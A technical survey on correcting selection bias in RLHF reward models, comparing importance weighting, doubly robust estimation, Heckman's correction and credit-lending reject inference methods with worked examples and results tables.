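Nguyen and colleagues found that the average importance ratio over the old responses fell as training went on, which by Chatterjee and Diaconis's result is a symptom of having too few samples. The drop was useful here because small weights mean small updates, and training gradually came to a halt before the policy got worse. Nguyen and colleagues describe this effect as implicit early stopping and call the biased estimate "a blessing in disguise". IS-DPO therefore doesn't need a separate evaluation set to find a stopping point.

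Other ways of limiting departures from the old policy can have a similar effect. χPO uses no importance weights but penalizes large departures more heavily than DPO does. It scored slightly higher than IS-DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (6.9% against 6.3%) but did worse on the dialogue data.

### Estimating weights from a few new labels

IW-DPO needs a small set of labeled comparisons from the setting where people will use the model. Lodkaew and colleagues reduce every comparison to either its DPO loss or the two rewards that DPO implies for its responses, then estimate how much more common each value is in the small set than in the training data. This ratio is far easier to estimate for one or two numbers than for whole texts, but two very different comparisons with the same loss get the same weight.

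Because the small set includes labels, the method can also respond to changes in what people prefer, which the other two can't detect. The researchers tested it on three mixtures of training data. The first combined helpful but harmful answers with harmless ones, and only the harmless kind mattered in use. The second combined science fiction prompts with science prompts. The third combined labels from American and Indian annotators, and the target was the Indian labels. The gains were larger in the first two cases than in the third, and performance got worse as the shift became more severe.

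In each case, the training data already contained some comparisons of the right kind, so they only had to be given more weight. Weighting can't do this for responses that the old policy never wrote. In *DORM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues go further and drop the probability ratio altogether, instead adjusting the weights of a reward model's training comparisons to improve its results on a validation set. This can reduce the influence of noisy labels, but it corrects for a new policy only if the validation set contains that policy's responses.

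### Combining weights with a preference model

Statisticians have another way to reduce the damage from extreme weights, which is to use them only to correct a model's errors. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied this idea to preference data. Their method estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's responses to the old policy's, then trains the new policy to raise that estimate:

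estimate = average predicted win rate + average of ½ · (w₁ − w₂) · (choice − prediction).

The first term comes from a preference model that compares fresh responses from the new policy with old ones. The second term is based on the model's errors on the labeled pairs. The choice is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and w₁ and w₂ are the two responses' probability ratios. Suppose the ratios are 3 and 1, and the model gave the first response a 90% chance of winning, but the person chose the second. This pair contributes −0.9 to the average in the second term. The estimate goes down because the model overrated a response that is more likely under the new policy.

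The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that with enough data it becomes accurate if either the preference model or the old policy's probabilities are correct. One part of its error is proportional to the product of the errors in these two inputs, so it disappears when either input is correct. When developers know exactly which policy wrote the responses, even a badly misspecified preference model won't bias the result.

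The weights are also less extreme than in OCRM because the method compares a new response with an old one, so each term contains the ratio for one response instead of the product of two. By the e^KL rule, 278,496 pairs would cover a policy that had moved by about 12.5 nats instead of 6, which is still less than the tens of nats in the OCRM experiments. The proofs assume that the ratios have an upper limit, and Xu and colleagues clip large ratios. Clipping weakens the correction most for the responses whose probability has risen most.

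One test of the estimate used movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the judge. The true win rate of the new policy was 68.1%. When random numbers replaced the preference model but the old policy was correct, the estimate still became much more accurate as the number of comparisons grew. When the preference model and the old policy were both wrong, the estimate hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

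They trained on the human comparisons of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. A judge based on GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's summaries to those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. On dialogue, the version that shared PPO's reward model beat PPO 57% of the time and did about as well as DPO. The comparison with PPO is more useful because both methods relied on the same learned scores. But their method maximizes the chance of beating the old policy, while PPO maximizes the average score, so the 57% can't be credited to the correction term alone.

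*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate to evaluate a system instead of training one. It starts with ratings by a language model playing different personas, then corrects them with reweighted human ratings to account for covariate shift and selection bias. It estimates only a single average rating, which requires much less of the weights than fitting a reward model that has to score many different responses correctly.

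## Does Heckman's correction apply to reward models?

Heckman designed his correction for labels that are missing for unrecorded reasons. It does little when a known policy writes the responses and people label every sampled pair, because selection then depends only on the text. It is better suited to ratings that users choose to leave, but it still needs a variable that affects who leaves a rating without affecting the rating itself. Developers would usually have to create that variable through randomization. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language reward model that uses the correction, so the evidence comes from simulations, tabular data and search engines.

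### Two equations with related errors

The textbook application is to wages. Economists who want to know how education affects pay can observe wages only for people with jobs, and those people differ from everyone else in ways that no survey records. Heckman's 1979 model therefore has one equation for who gets observed and another for what the observation is. For users' ratings of single responses, the equations would be

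a rating exists if g(x, z) + u > 0

rating = R(x) + ε.

Here x is the text, z is the other recorded features, and R(x) is the average rating the text would get if every user left one. The selection index g(x, z) is higher when the recorded features make a rating more likely. The errors u and ε contain everything unrecorded, such as the user's mood. They are assumed to be jointly normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ.

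If ρ is zero, ratings are missing at random. If ρ is positive, the users who leave ratings tend to like the response more than its text would predict, and the average of the observed ratings is

R(x) + ρ · σ · λ(g), where λ(g) = φ(g) / Φ(g).

φ(g) is the height of the standard normal curve at g, Φ(g) is the area to its left, and λ is called the inverse Mills ratio. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the formula gives:

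| Selection index | Chance of a rating | λ | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 16% | 1.53 | 0.76 |
| −2 | 2% | 2.37 | 1.19 |

The responses that users seldom rate are the most overrated, because they are rated only when u is unusually large. A response with an index of −1 gains 0.62 points over an equally good one with an index of 1. An error shared by every response would do no harm, since training a policy depends on differences in score. But this error differs between responses, so a policy trained on these scores would drift toward the kinds of response that few users rate. If annoyed users rate more, ρ is negative and the same responses are underrated instead.

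### Why the method needs an instrument

Heckman's two-step estimator works as follows:

1. Fit a probit model, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from the normal curve, to whether each response got a rating. This uses all responses, rated or not, and gives each one a selection index.
2. Compute λ from the index of each rated response.
3. Fit the ratings with R(x) + c · λ, where c is an extra coefficient that estimates ρσ.
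4. Score new responses with R(x) alone.

Step 3 has to separate the effect of the text from the effect of selection. Suppose a certain kind of response would average 2.00 if every user rated it. Some users see a prominent request to rate it, which gives them an index of 1 and a λ of 0.29. Others see no request and have an index of −1 and a λ of 1.53. The ratings average 2.14 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The averages differ by 0.62 and the values of λ by 1.24, so c is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 × 0.29 from 2.14 recovers the 2.00.

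The request to rate is an instrument because it affects whether a rating exists but, by assumption, not what the rating is. This assumption is called an exclusion restriction. Without an instrument, every response with the same text has the same index. A developer who sees an average of 2.40 at an index of 0 can't tell whether the response deserves 2.40 and ρ is zero, or deserves 2.00 and selection added 0.40.

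A linear model can still produce an estimate without an instrument, because λ is slightly curved and a linear R(x) isn't. Between indexes of −1 and 1, a straight line through the endpoints misses λ by at most about 0.11, so the estimate depends on a slight curvature that exists only if the errors are normal. A neural reward model can reproduce that curvature as part of R(x), so the two-step estimator can't separate selection bias from reward.

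### Simulated and tabular data

Howe, an independent researcher, applied the correction to neural networks in the hidden-factor simulation described earlier. In one version, a recorded random variable also affected selection and served as the instrument, while in the other it had no effect on selection. The table shows results at a correlation of 0.9 for the regions where labels were rare. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside intervals meant to contain 90% of them. The average prediction error is in parentheses.

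| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% (0.44) | 28.8% |
| Exact importance weights | 43.1% (0.68) | – |
| Heckman, two-step | 88.9% (0.002) | 40.3% (0.78) |
| Heckman, both equations fitted together | 89.1% (about 0) | 84.7% (0.58) |

With an instrument, the two-step version removed almost all of the error. Importance weighting made the predictions worse than they were with no correction, even though the weights came from the true selection probabilities given the recorded variables. Weighting gives more influence to the few labeled points in regions that selection avoided, where the hidden factor had to be most extreme for a point to be labeled.

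Without the instrument, the two-step version probably achieved very little. Its average error was 0.78, and Heckman's formula puts the uncorrected error in those regions between about 0.5 and 0.9. The 84.7% coverage from fitting both equations together is misleading. Predictions from the five networks in that ensemble varied so much that the intervals were wide enough to contain most outcomes, but the predictions were still off by 0.58 on average. The estimated correlation was 0.14.

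These conditions favor the method because the simulated errors were jointly normal, as it assumes. Howe also used real data on California house prices and wine quality, removing labels by a known rule that again included a random instrument. At a correlation of 0.8, the two-step version reduced calibration error in the rarely labeled regions from 0.201 to 0.051 for houses, but only from 0.223 to 0.138 for wine. Exact importance weights did worse than no correction on both datasets.

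A more realistic case had no instrument. Researchers choose which benchmark results to publish, so Howe fitted Heckman's model to public tables of results. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached 1 or −1, a common sign that the data can't determine it.

Even with an instrument, when Howe fitted both equations together from the start, the neural network was flexible enough to absorb the selection effect into its predictions. One estimate of the correlation was 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Howe solved this by holding the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data. Reward models are far larger and often train for a single pass, so the two-step version would be safer for them.

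### Search engines trained on their own clicks

Search engines have a selection problem much like the one in RLHF. An earlier ranker decides which documents users see, and a new ranker learns from clicks on those documents. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) adapts Heckman's correction to this setting in a method called Heckman-rank. The method fits a probit model that predicts whether each document was shown, using both shown and unshown documents, then includes λ as a predictor in a linear model of clicks.

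They tested it on search data from Yahoo, in which experts had judged every document's relevance. A ranker trained on 1% of these judgments ordered the documents for the remaining queries. Simulated users then clicked on relevant documents, but only among the top k results and less often further down the list. The main competitor was a form of importance weighting that counts clicks on lower results more heavily. This can correct for documents that users rarely notice, but not for documents they had no chance of seeing.

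On the smaller dataset, with 1,266 queries, Heckman-rank did better than weighting when position had little or no effect on clicks. When the chance of a click was proportional to one over the rank, Heckman-rank did better on one measure of ranking quality and worse on the other. When the chance of a click fell more steeply with rank, it did worse on both. On the larger dataset, with about 20,000 queries, it did better at every level of position bias, as measured by the average rank of relevant documents. It was also less sensitive to noise. When 10% of clicks went to irrelevant documents and users saw at most 15 results, weighting did worse than no correction, while Heckman-rank was much less affected.

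These gains probably did not come from correcting hidden selection. The probit model used no features beyond those in the click model, so there was no instrument. There was also no hidden factor to correct for, because the earlier ranker chose documents by those same features. Ovaisi and colleagues also kept the λ term when they ranked new documents, whereas Heckman's method drops it.

The λ term did estimate how likely the earlier ranker was to show each document. That ranker had learned from true relevance judgments, so its choices were useful evidence that noisy clicks couldn't corrupt. This could explain both the gains and the robustness to noise. The nearest equivalent in reward modeling would be to add a term for the old policy's probability to the score, which the KL penalty already does.

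### Pairs, edits and ratings

When people label every pair that a known policy generates, the selection error u is independent of the reward error ε. The coefficient on λ should then be near zero, and the corrected reward model would be nearly the same as the ordinary one. So the correction doesn't help with misspecification. A linear model fitted to a curved reward would still be linear, whatever the value of λ.

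A possible exception is when the reward model can't represent something that matters, as in the earlier example of confident but wrong answers. Importance weights can still handle that case if they aren't too extreme. They failed in Howe's simulation because the selection probabilities left out the hidden factor.

Heckman's model also fits comparisons badly because they are symmetric. In a comparison, ε is the part of a person's preference for the first response that the text doesn't explain. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of ε but doesn't change whether the pair gets a label. If the order is arbitrary, a constant correlation between ε and the selection error must therefore equal its own negative, so it must be zero. Selection can still distort comparison data, for example when developers keep only the pairs on which three judges agree, but Heckman's single correlation can't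 describe that distortion.

Edited answers avoid the symmetry problem because the original and the edited version have different roles. But the edited version always wins, so there is no variation in the outcome to model. Also, when a user accepts an answer as it is or gives up on it, no edited version exists, so the probit model has no pair of texts to use. An edit could still serve as a rating of the original answer.

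Voluntary ratings of single responses fit Heckman's model most closely, but the model assumes that the chance of a rating steadily rises or steadily falls with the part of satisfaction its variables don't explain. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality*, describe a different pattern, in which the users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are mostly very satisfied or very dissatisfied. The correlation that Heckman's model estimates could then be near zero even if the ratings are far from representative.

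They simulated such ratings on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The share of positive ratings differed from the true share of good responses by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that allowed for selection but had no outside information about response rates were still off by 22 to 33 points.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 conversations produce 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. This would happen if 25% of the users were satisfied and 4% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users left a rating. It would also happen if 80% were satisfied, and 1.25% of them and 15% of the others left a rating. Without assumptions about the 960 users who left no rating, the share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 1% to 97%.

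Prior assumptions about response rates reduced the error in Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation to between 4 and 13 points. They say that an operator can get the necessary quantities from the feedback channel without true labels, which seems too optimistic. The data already include the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, so the extra information has to be an assumption about how readily satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Checking that assumption would require labels from some of the users who gave no feedback.

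### Methods that do without an instrument

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes the closest existing method to Heckman's correction for language models. It trains on signals such as a user copying an answer. One network predicts whether the user liked the response, and another predicts whether the user would act on it. The method assumes that liking and acting are independent once the text is known, so it leaves out the correlation that Heckman's model accounts for.

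The method also has a similar identification problem. A user copies a response only if they both like it and act on that, so the chance of a copy is the product of the two predictions. If users copy 30% of the responses of some kind, they may like all of them and copy 30% of those they like, or like 30% and copy all of those. We can't tell which from the copies alone. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that it already divides the cases correctly.

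In simulations, the method explained 52% of the variance in preferences on one dataset, compared with 15% when every uncopied response counted as disliked. But judging by the description of the procedure, simulated users who liked a response copied it at the same rate whatever its text, so the results don't show how well the method handles responses that users like but rarely copy. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also learns from user feedback, but it reweights the feedback by the estimated chance that users would give it, which doesn't correct for hidden selection.

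Another approach replaces the instrument with a shadow variable, which predicts the label but has no effect on who leaves one once the label and the other recorded features are known. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) calls Heckman's model a strong parametric assumption and proposes having a language model read the chat transcripts of customers who left no rating. These readings narrow the range of possible answers but don't produce a single estimate.

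To help a reward model, such a reading would have to contain information that isn't in the text the reward model already uses. A language model's opinion of a response depends only on that response, so it adds nothing if the model of who leaves ratings already accounts for the full text. The user's later messages could be more useful, but a user who types a complaint may also be more likely to click thumbs-down, and a reading of those messages would then fail as a shadow variable.

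Weak shadow variables also require much more data. In a simulation in *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026), 2 million observations had an effective sample size of about 96,000 when missingness depended strongly on the outcome. Bücker points out that a characteristic can't be a valid shadow variable if whoever selects the cases uses it to predict the outcome. This would rule out any quality score that developers use to decide which responses go to labelers.

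### Candidate instruments

Among responses with the same text, a usable instrument has to noticeably change the chance that a response gets a label. Developers can check this in their own data, but they can't use the same data to confirm that the instrument doesn't affect what the label is. To confirm that, they need a good design or a small group in which everyone gives a label.

**Requests for ratings.** An app could show a request to rate after a randomly chosen share of responses. This is the most promising candidate, because the request comes after the response and can't alter its text. But its timing probably affects the rating. At Meta, end-of-conversation ratings rewarded thanks and good wishes, so a later request would change what users were judging. It would be safer to keep the timing fixed and randomize whether the request appears or how prominent it is. The request could also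 annoy people or draw in users who click without thinking. Paying some users to rate everything would help to detect these problems.

Even with a valid request, the correction uses ratings inefficiently. Suppose a developer shows the request after 10,000 responses of one kind and omits it after another 10,000, and the request raises the share of users who rate from 2% to 10%. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the 200 unprompted ratings would average 0.33 points higher than the 1,000 prompted ones, a difference large enough to detect. But the corrected average would have a standard error of about 0.19, and about 27 ratings from randomly chosen users who all answered would be just as precise. A reward model could lose less precision by estimating one correlation across many kinds of response, provided the correlation is the same for all of them.

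Howe suggests the annotator, site or batch that produced a label as a natural instrument. If developers assign annotators at random and let them skip items, some will skip more than others. But a person who skips hard cases may also judge the remaining ones more strictly. Developers could test this by giving all annotators the same items and not letting anyone skip, then reject the instrument if frequent skippers choose differently. A better instrument would be permission to skip, given to the same annotators on randomly chosen days. Batches are a poor choice whenever the policy, the guidelines or the product changes between them, as the product and the policies did at Meta.

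Randomly assigning models does little to correct for selection in voluntary ratings. For a given text, a hidden model identity has no obvious way to affect whether the user rates it, so the instrument has no strength. If the interface shows the model's name, the name could influence the rating directly, which would make the instrument invalid. Random assignment is much more useful when users would otherwise choose the model themselves, because it removes that selection instead of correcting for it afterward.

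### Logs combined with a small experiment

*The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies the case where users choose which model they use. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and also rate that model's summaries higher than other readers would. Differences in average ratings in the logs then reflect both the quality of the models and the tastes of the people who chose them.

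Jin and Syrgkanis's solution needs a small experiment that assigns models at random and collects a score for every output. Developers use these scores to train a reward model to predict the average user's score from the prompt and the output. They then run each candidate model on saved prompts and average the predicted scores. Jin and Syrgkanis proved that this gives the correct average value for each model. Their proof doesn't need the logs, which can only make the estimates more precise.

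The proof requires that the rerun outputs match what the models would have produced and that the saved prompts represent the users of interest. It also covers only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's hidden preferences influence the later prompts and, through them, the outputs.

They tested several ways of using the logs on news summaries from 20 models. They measured regret, the average shortfall in score from picking a model other than the best one for each article. With 2,000 logged scores and 20 randomized ones, training on the randomized scores alone gave a regret of 0.0170, compared with 0.0128 for the best method that used the logs. With 200 randomized scores, training on those alone did slightly better, at 0.0121 against 0.0128.

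Relying on logs is probably riskier than these figures suggest. Jin and Syrgkanis created both the logs and the experiment by resampling one fixed set of outputs that a language model had scored, and they simulated the users' choices. Training on the logs alone had the second-best average rank of six methods across 48 settings, which suggests the simulated choices did little harm. Real users' reasons for choosing a model could be more closely related to their ratings.

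For reward modeling, the most important condition is that the outputs to be scored lie within the support of the experiment. Randomly assigning models to users removes the effect of users' choices, but the scores still cover only what those models wrote, and a new policy can produce outputs outside that range.

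## What can reward modeling take from reject inference in lending?

Reject inference methods use declined applicants to build a lender's scoring model, even though nobody saw whether those applicants would have repaid. The first of these methods date from the late 1970s. When researchers could check them against real repayments, most made little difference or made predictions worse, and the best one recovered only part of the loss. Like declined applicants, a new policy's unlabeled responses show what the reward model will have to score but contain little evidence of how good they are.

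### Six ways to treat a declined applicant

Suppose a lender sorts 1,000 applicants into three bands by their old score and accepts 580 of them. In the lower two bands, staff also turned people down for reasons they didn't record, so the declined applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score. The lender can't see the last column.

| Score band | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults among accepted | Declined | Defaults if the lender had accepted them |
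|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 0 | – |
| Middle | 300 | 150 | 15 (10%) | 150 | 30 (20%) |
| Low | 300 | 30 | 6 (20%) | 270 | 108 (40%) |

The true default rate among all applicants is 17.9%, but the accepted loans alone suggest 7.1%.

Augmentation gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the declined ones. Here, each accepted applicant counts twice in the middle band and ten times in the low band, which gives an estimate of 11.0%. This is importance weighting, with the chance of acceptance in place of the old policy's probability. The estimate would be correct if accepted and declined applicants with the same score defaulted equally often.

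Extrapolation fits a model to the accepted applicants, uses it to label the declined ones, and then fits a new model to everyone. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models*, Crook and Banasik (2002) set the cut-off for these labels so that the predicted number of defaults among accepted applicants matches the actual number. In the example, the closest match labels the whole low band as defaulters, and the estimate jumps to 31.1%. If the lender kept the predicted probabilities instead of turning them into yes-or-no labels, the estimate would be 11.0% again, because those probabilities are based only on data from accepted applicants.

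Parceling assumes that declined applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores, by a factor the lender chooses, and randomly assigns labels to match the assumed rates. Doubling the default rates gives the correct answer, 17.9%, while tripling them gives 24.8%. The accepted loans fit both assumptions equally well.

In self-training, a lender uses its model to label only the declined applicants with the most confident predictions, adds them to the training data, refits the model and repeats. A lender can also buy credit bureau data, which may show how declined applicants handled loans from other lenders.

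Finally, the lender can approve some of the declined applicants at random. Approving a tenth of them would mean 42 loans and about 14 defaults. The resulting estimate would be right on average, with a standard error of about 3 points, and wouldn't need any assumption about how declined applicants behave.

### Checking the methods against real repayments

Specialists still disagree about whether reject inference is worth doing. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls its practical benefits questionable. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some people attribute any gain to chance, while others expect moderate improvements. The dispute is hard to settle because lenders rarely find out whether declined applicants would have repaid.

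Crook and Banasik had data from a lender that accepted almost everyone who applied during part of 1997. The lender also recorded whom it would normally have declined, so they could fit a model to the applicants it would normally have accepted and test it on the whole group. They measured ranking accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one.

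Under the lender's normal rules, which would have accepted about two thirds of applicants, there was almost nothing to correct. A model fitted to accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.784 for a model fitted to everyone. Augmentation lowered the first model's AUC to 0.777.

To simulate stricter lenders, they then fitted a scoring model to 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to rank 9,668 applicants from England and Wales, and treated only those ranked highest as accepted.

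| Share accepted | AUC tested on accepted applicants | AUC tested on all applicants | AUC with augmentation, tested on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.865 | 0.782 | 0.737 |
| 40% | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.710 |
| 60% | 0.818 | 0.801 | 0.792 |
| 80% | 0.811 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| 100% | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.805 |

The strictest lender's model was the worst of the five, but the lender would have thought it was the best. Augmentation did the most harm to the two strictest lenders, who had the most to gain from a correction.

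Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, show why. When the lender accepted only the top fifth of applicants, 167 accepted applicants who looked like probable rejects represented 5,157 declined ones. Thirty-seven of the 167 represented 4,641 of those declined applicants, or about 125 each. Of the 167, 150 (90%) repaid, compared with only 61% of the declined applicants. The weights therefore relied on very few people, who were much more likely to repay than those they represented.

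Reweighting is better suited to reward modeling than to lending because a language model samples its responses at random with known probabilities. A lender that follows a strict cut-off never accepts anyone below it, so no weighting can make the accepted applicants represent the rest. Even in reward modeling, though, heavily weighted examples are scarce.

Extrapolation made almost no difference, and Crook and Banasik call it "both useless and harmless". For the strictest lender, the share of applicants that the model classified correctly fell from 70.2% to 69.8%, and for the lender that accepted 80%, it rose from 72.5% to 72.6%.

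The strictest lender's model classified 70.2% of all applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for a model fitted to everyone. Moving the strictest lender's cut-off to match the true number of defaulters would have raised its model's accuracy to 72.6%, closing about two thirds of the gap. A reward model trained on comparisons has no such cut-off, so it could benefit only from a better ranking.

### Self-training with safeguards

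The most encouraging results come from Kozodoi and colleagues, who tested ten approaches on small loans in Spain. Their data covered 39,579 accepted applicants, 18,047 declined ones and a test group of 1,967 people whom the lender, Monedo, had approved at random. In the test group, 66% defaulted, compared with 39% of the accepted applicants.

Ordinary self-training can go wrong when the declined applicants differ from the accepted ones, because the model may be confidently mistaken about them and then learn from its own mistakes. The researchers' method, bias-aware self-learning, adds several safeguards:

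1. Measure how much each declined applicant resembles the accepted ones. Drop those who differ most, since their labels would be unreliable, and those who differ least, since they would add little.
2. Fit a simple logistic regression to the accepted applicants and use it to score a random part of the remaining pool.
3. Label only the applicants with the most extreme scores, and add more predicted defaulters than predicted good borrowers.
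4. Train a more powerful model, based on decision trees, on the enlarged dataset.
5. Repeat until an estimate of the model's accuracy on all applicants stops improving.

The table shows results for the randomly approved group. The last column shows what the average default rate would be if the lender accepted the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Training method | AUC | Default rate among accepted |
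|---|---|---|
| Ignore declined applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by credit-bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Augmentation | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning beat every other method by more than the standard errors of about 0.1 to 0.2 points. But the gain is modest. In simulations, where the researchers knew every applicant's outcome, the method recovered only about a quarter of the loss from selection and helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants.

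The process added no new repayment data, so the improvement had to come from assumptions that were roughly true. One was that declined applicants default more often. Another was that the simple relationships among accepted applicants continue beyond their range, where a logistic regression can extrapolate but decision trees can't. The first step, which drops the most and least familiar applicants, contributed the most. Labeling everyone made the dataset less biased, but labeling a few carefully chosen applicants gave better predictions because wrong labels did more harm than the remaining bias.

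*Balancing Performance and Inclusion* uses a similar combination of outlier detection and confident labels, and reports a trade-off. Its method was competitive on ordinary AUC and outperformed established methods on a measure designed for reject inference.

### Evaluation gained more than training

Kozodoi and colleagues got larger gains from using declined applicants to test models than from using them to train models. Their method, Bayesian evaluation, takes each declined applicant's chance of default from an earlier scoring model and randomly labels the applicant as a defaulter with that probability. It computes the new model's accuracy on accepted and declined applicants together, repeats this with new random labels, and averages the results.

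On the Spanish data, testing on accepted applicants alone gave an AUC that was typically off by 0.123. Bayesian evaluation reduced the error to 0.011. In one simulation, testing on accepted applicants gave a predicted default rate of about 1%, when the true rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation corrected a little over half of that error. In further tests, it was still more accurate than testing on accepted applicants when the earlier model's probabilities were badly distorted.

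The researchers estimate that better evaluation would earn a lender an extra $29.27 on an average loan of $375, because it helps the lender decide how many applicants to accept. Better training would earn an extra $2.97. The $29.27 figure is hard to reconcile with their own upper estimate of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, which comes to about $21 per loan. Even half of that $21 would be several times the gain from better training.

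Developers could test a reward model in the same way on pairs of the new policy's responses, but the random labels would have to come from a different model. If the reward model supplied them, its estimated accuracy would be its own average confidence. A model that scored the two responses in every pair 3 points apart would appear 95% accurate, even if it ranked every pair wrongly.

### A bank whose data could not settle the question

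These methods mostly assume that recorded features explain who got a loan. Lenders often suspect that unrecorded reasons matter too, and a 2013 study of a German bank tried to correct for them. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. Bücker, who co-wrote the study, has now reanalyzed it and found that the data can't determine the correction.

The study estimated how strongly acceptance depended on whether an applicant would repay, beyond what the bank's 13 recorded characteristics could explain. Separating this dependence from the effect of the characteristics required a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but plays no part in the bank's decision. The study used the number of months at the current address, because it had almost no effect on acceptance.

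Bücker reproduced 40 of the 41 published coefficients to three decimal places, so the original calculation was sound. But months at the current address hardly predicted repayment either, with a test statistic of 0.33 against the minimum of 10 that Bücker asks for. The original estimate implied that a good borrower's odds of acceptance were 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same recorded characteristics. The reanalysis gives a 95% range from 1.6 to about 630,000 and a 99% range with no lower limit. Bücker hasn't established that even the 95% range is wide enough.

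None of the other 12 characteristics would have worked, because only the credit-bureau score predicted repayment well enough. The bank relied heavily on that score when deciding whom to accept. The same problem appeared in data on 1.8 million applications to the American lender Lending Club. Bücker proved that the problem is unavoidable when a lender chooses applicants by the best available prediction of default.

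An exception is possible if a characteristic matters in a form that the lender's model can't represent, such as a squared term when the model is linear. The model must be unable to capture any of the characteristic's effect. As Bücker acknowledges, finding such a characteristic requires knowing something about the relationship the analyst is trying to estimate.

Bücker also asked what can be concluded from the data under a weaker assumption, that a good applicant is at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with identical records. Of the nine coefficients that looked significant among the bank's existing customers, only the one for the lowest credit-bureau class then keeps its sign with 95% confidence.

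The same warning applies to reward models trained on user ratings or on pairs that developers filtered by labeler agreement. A calculation can run without errors and still produce a precise-looking estimate that the data don't support.

### Accuracy that rises while the model gets worse

*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tested several reject inference methods over repeated cycles of lending and retraining, using two machine learning methods and three real datasets. It found that accuracy could rise while recall, the share of defaulters the model catches, collapsed.

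Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 test borrowers default, and a model catches 120 of them but wrongly flags 80 good borrowers. Its accuracy is 84% and its recall is 60%. Several cycles later, the lender's test data contain only 50 defaulters per 1,000 borrowers, because earlier models screened out most applicants who would have defaulted. A model that catches 5 of the 50 and wrongly flags 5 good borrowers has 95% accuracy but only 10% recall.

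Accuracy doesn't always move in this direction. *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), an earlier study of the same feedback loop, found that accuracy fell slightly. This inconsistency makes accuracy an even less useful signal of whether the loop is doing harm.

Their remedy is to approve a small share of declined applicants and observe what happens. Accuracy was highest when the lender approved none of them, but the lender screened out defaulters better when it approved some. In their experiments, approving 2% to 5% was enough to reveal how serious the problem was, at almost no cost.

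A similar decline in a reward model could go unnoticed if developers retrain it in rounds and add only pairs that it already ranks confidently. Its measured accuracy would rise because the test pairs had become easier. At Meta, by contrast, people labeled new pairs in every batch, so the older reward models' lower accuracy was visible.

### From applicants to responses

Each lending method has a counterpart in reward modeling. The last column of the table covers the errors that do the most damage in policy training, in which the reward model confidently gives a bad response a high score.

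| Lending method | Reward model version | Source of new information | Can it correct a confident error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Importance weights on old comparisons | None, but old labels count differently | Only if the old comparisons contain evidence against it |
| Extrapolation | The reward model labels all the new responses | None | No |
| Parceling | Lower scores for unfamiliar responses by a chosen amount | The developers' assumption | Only if the assumption is right |
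| Self-training | The reward model labels the pairs it finds clearest | The mix of new responses | Rarely |
| Credit-bureau data | A stronger model judges the new responses | The stronger model | Yes, where that model is right |
| Random loans | People judge a random sample of new responses | People | Yes |

The answers for extrapolation and self-training follow from the Bradley-Terry loss. Let z be the score gap between two responses, and let q be the probability that the label gives to the first one winning. The slope of the loss with respect to z is

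sigmoid(z) − q.

If the label is the reward model's own probability, q equals sigmoid(z) and the slope is zero, so training on the pair doesn't change the model. Crook and Banasik similarly found that extrapolation left their model almost unchanged. If the label instead marks the model's preferred first response as the winner, q is 1 and the slope is negative. Training then widens the gap whether or not the first response is better, so if the model was wrong, it becomes more confident in its error.

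Self-training can still help when errors are scattered. Suppose a reward model correctly marks down padded answers in 80% of the relevant pairs and favors them in the rest, with no pattern to its mistakes. A model retrained on the first model's labels may learn that padding is bad and apply that rule everywhere. But if the first model favors padding in 80% of the pairs, retraining will probably teach the new model that padding is good. Policy training makes the second case more likely, because it raises the probability of whatever the reward model overrates.

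Keeping only the clearest pairs doesn't remove this danger, because it keeps the pairs that the reward model gets wrong with high confidence. Bias-aware self-learning suggests that developers could protect against it better by leaving out the least familiar responses and labeling the others with a simpler model that generalizes differently from the one they are training.

### SAVE

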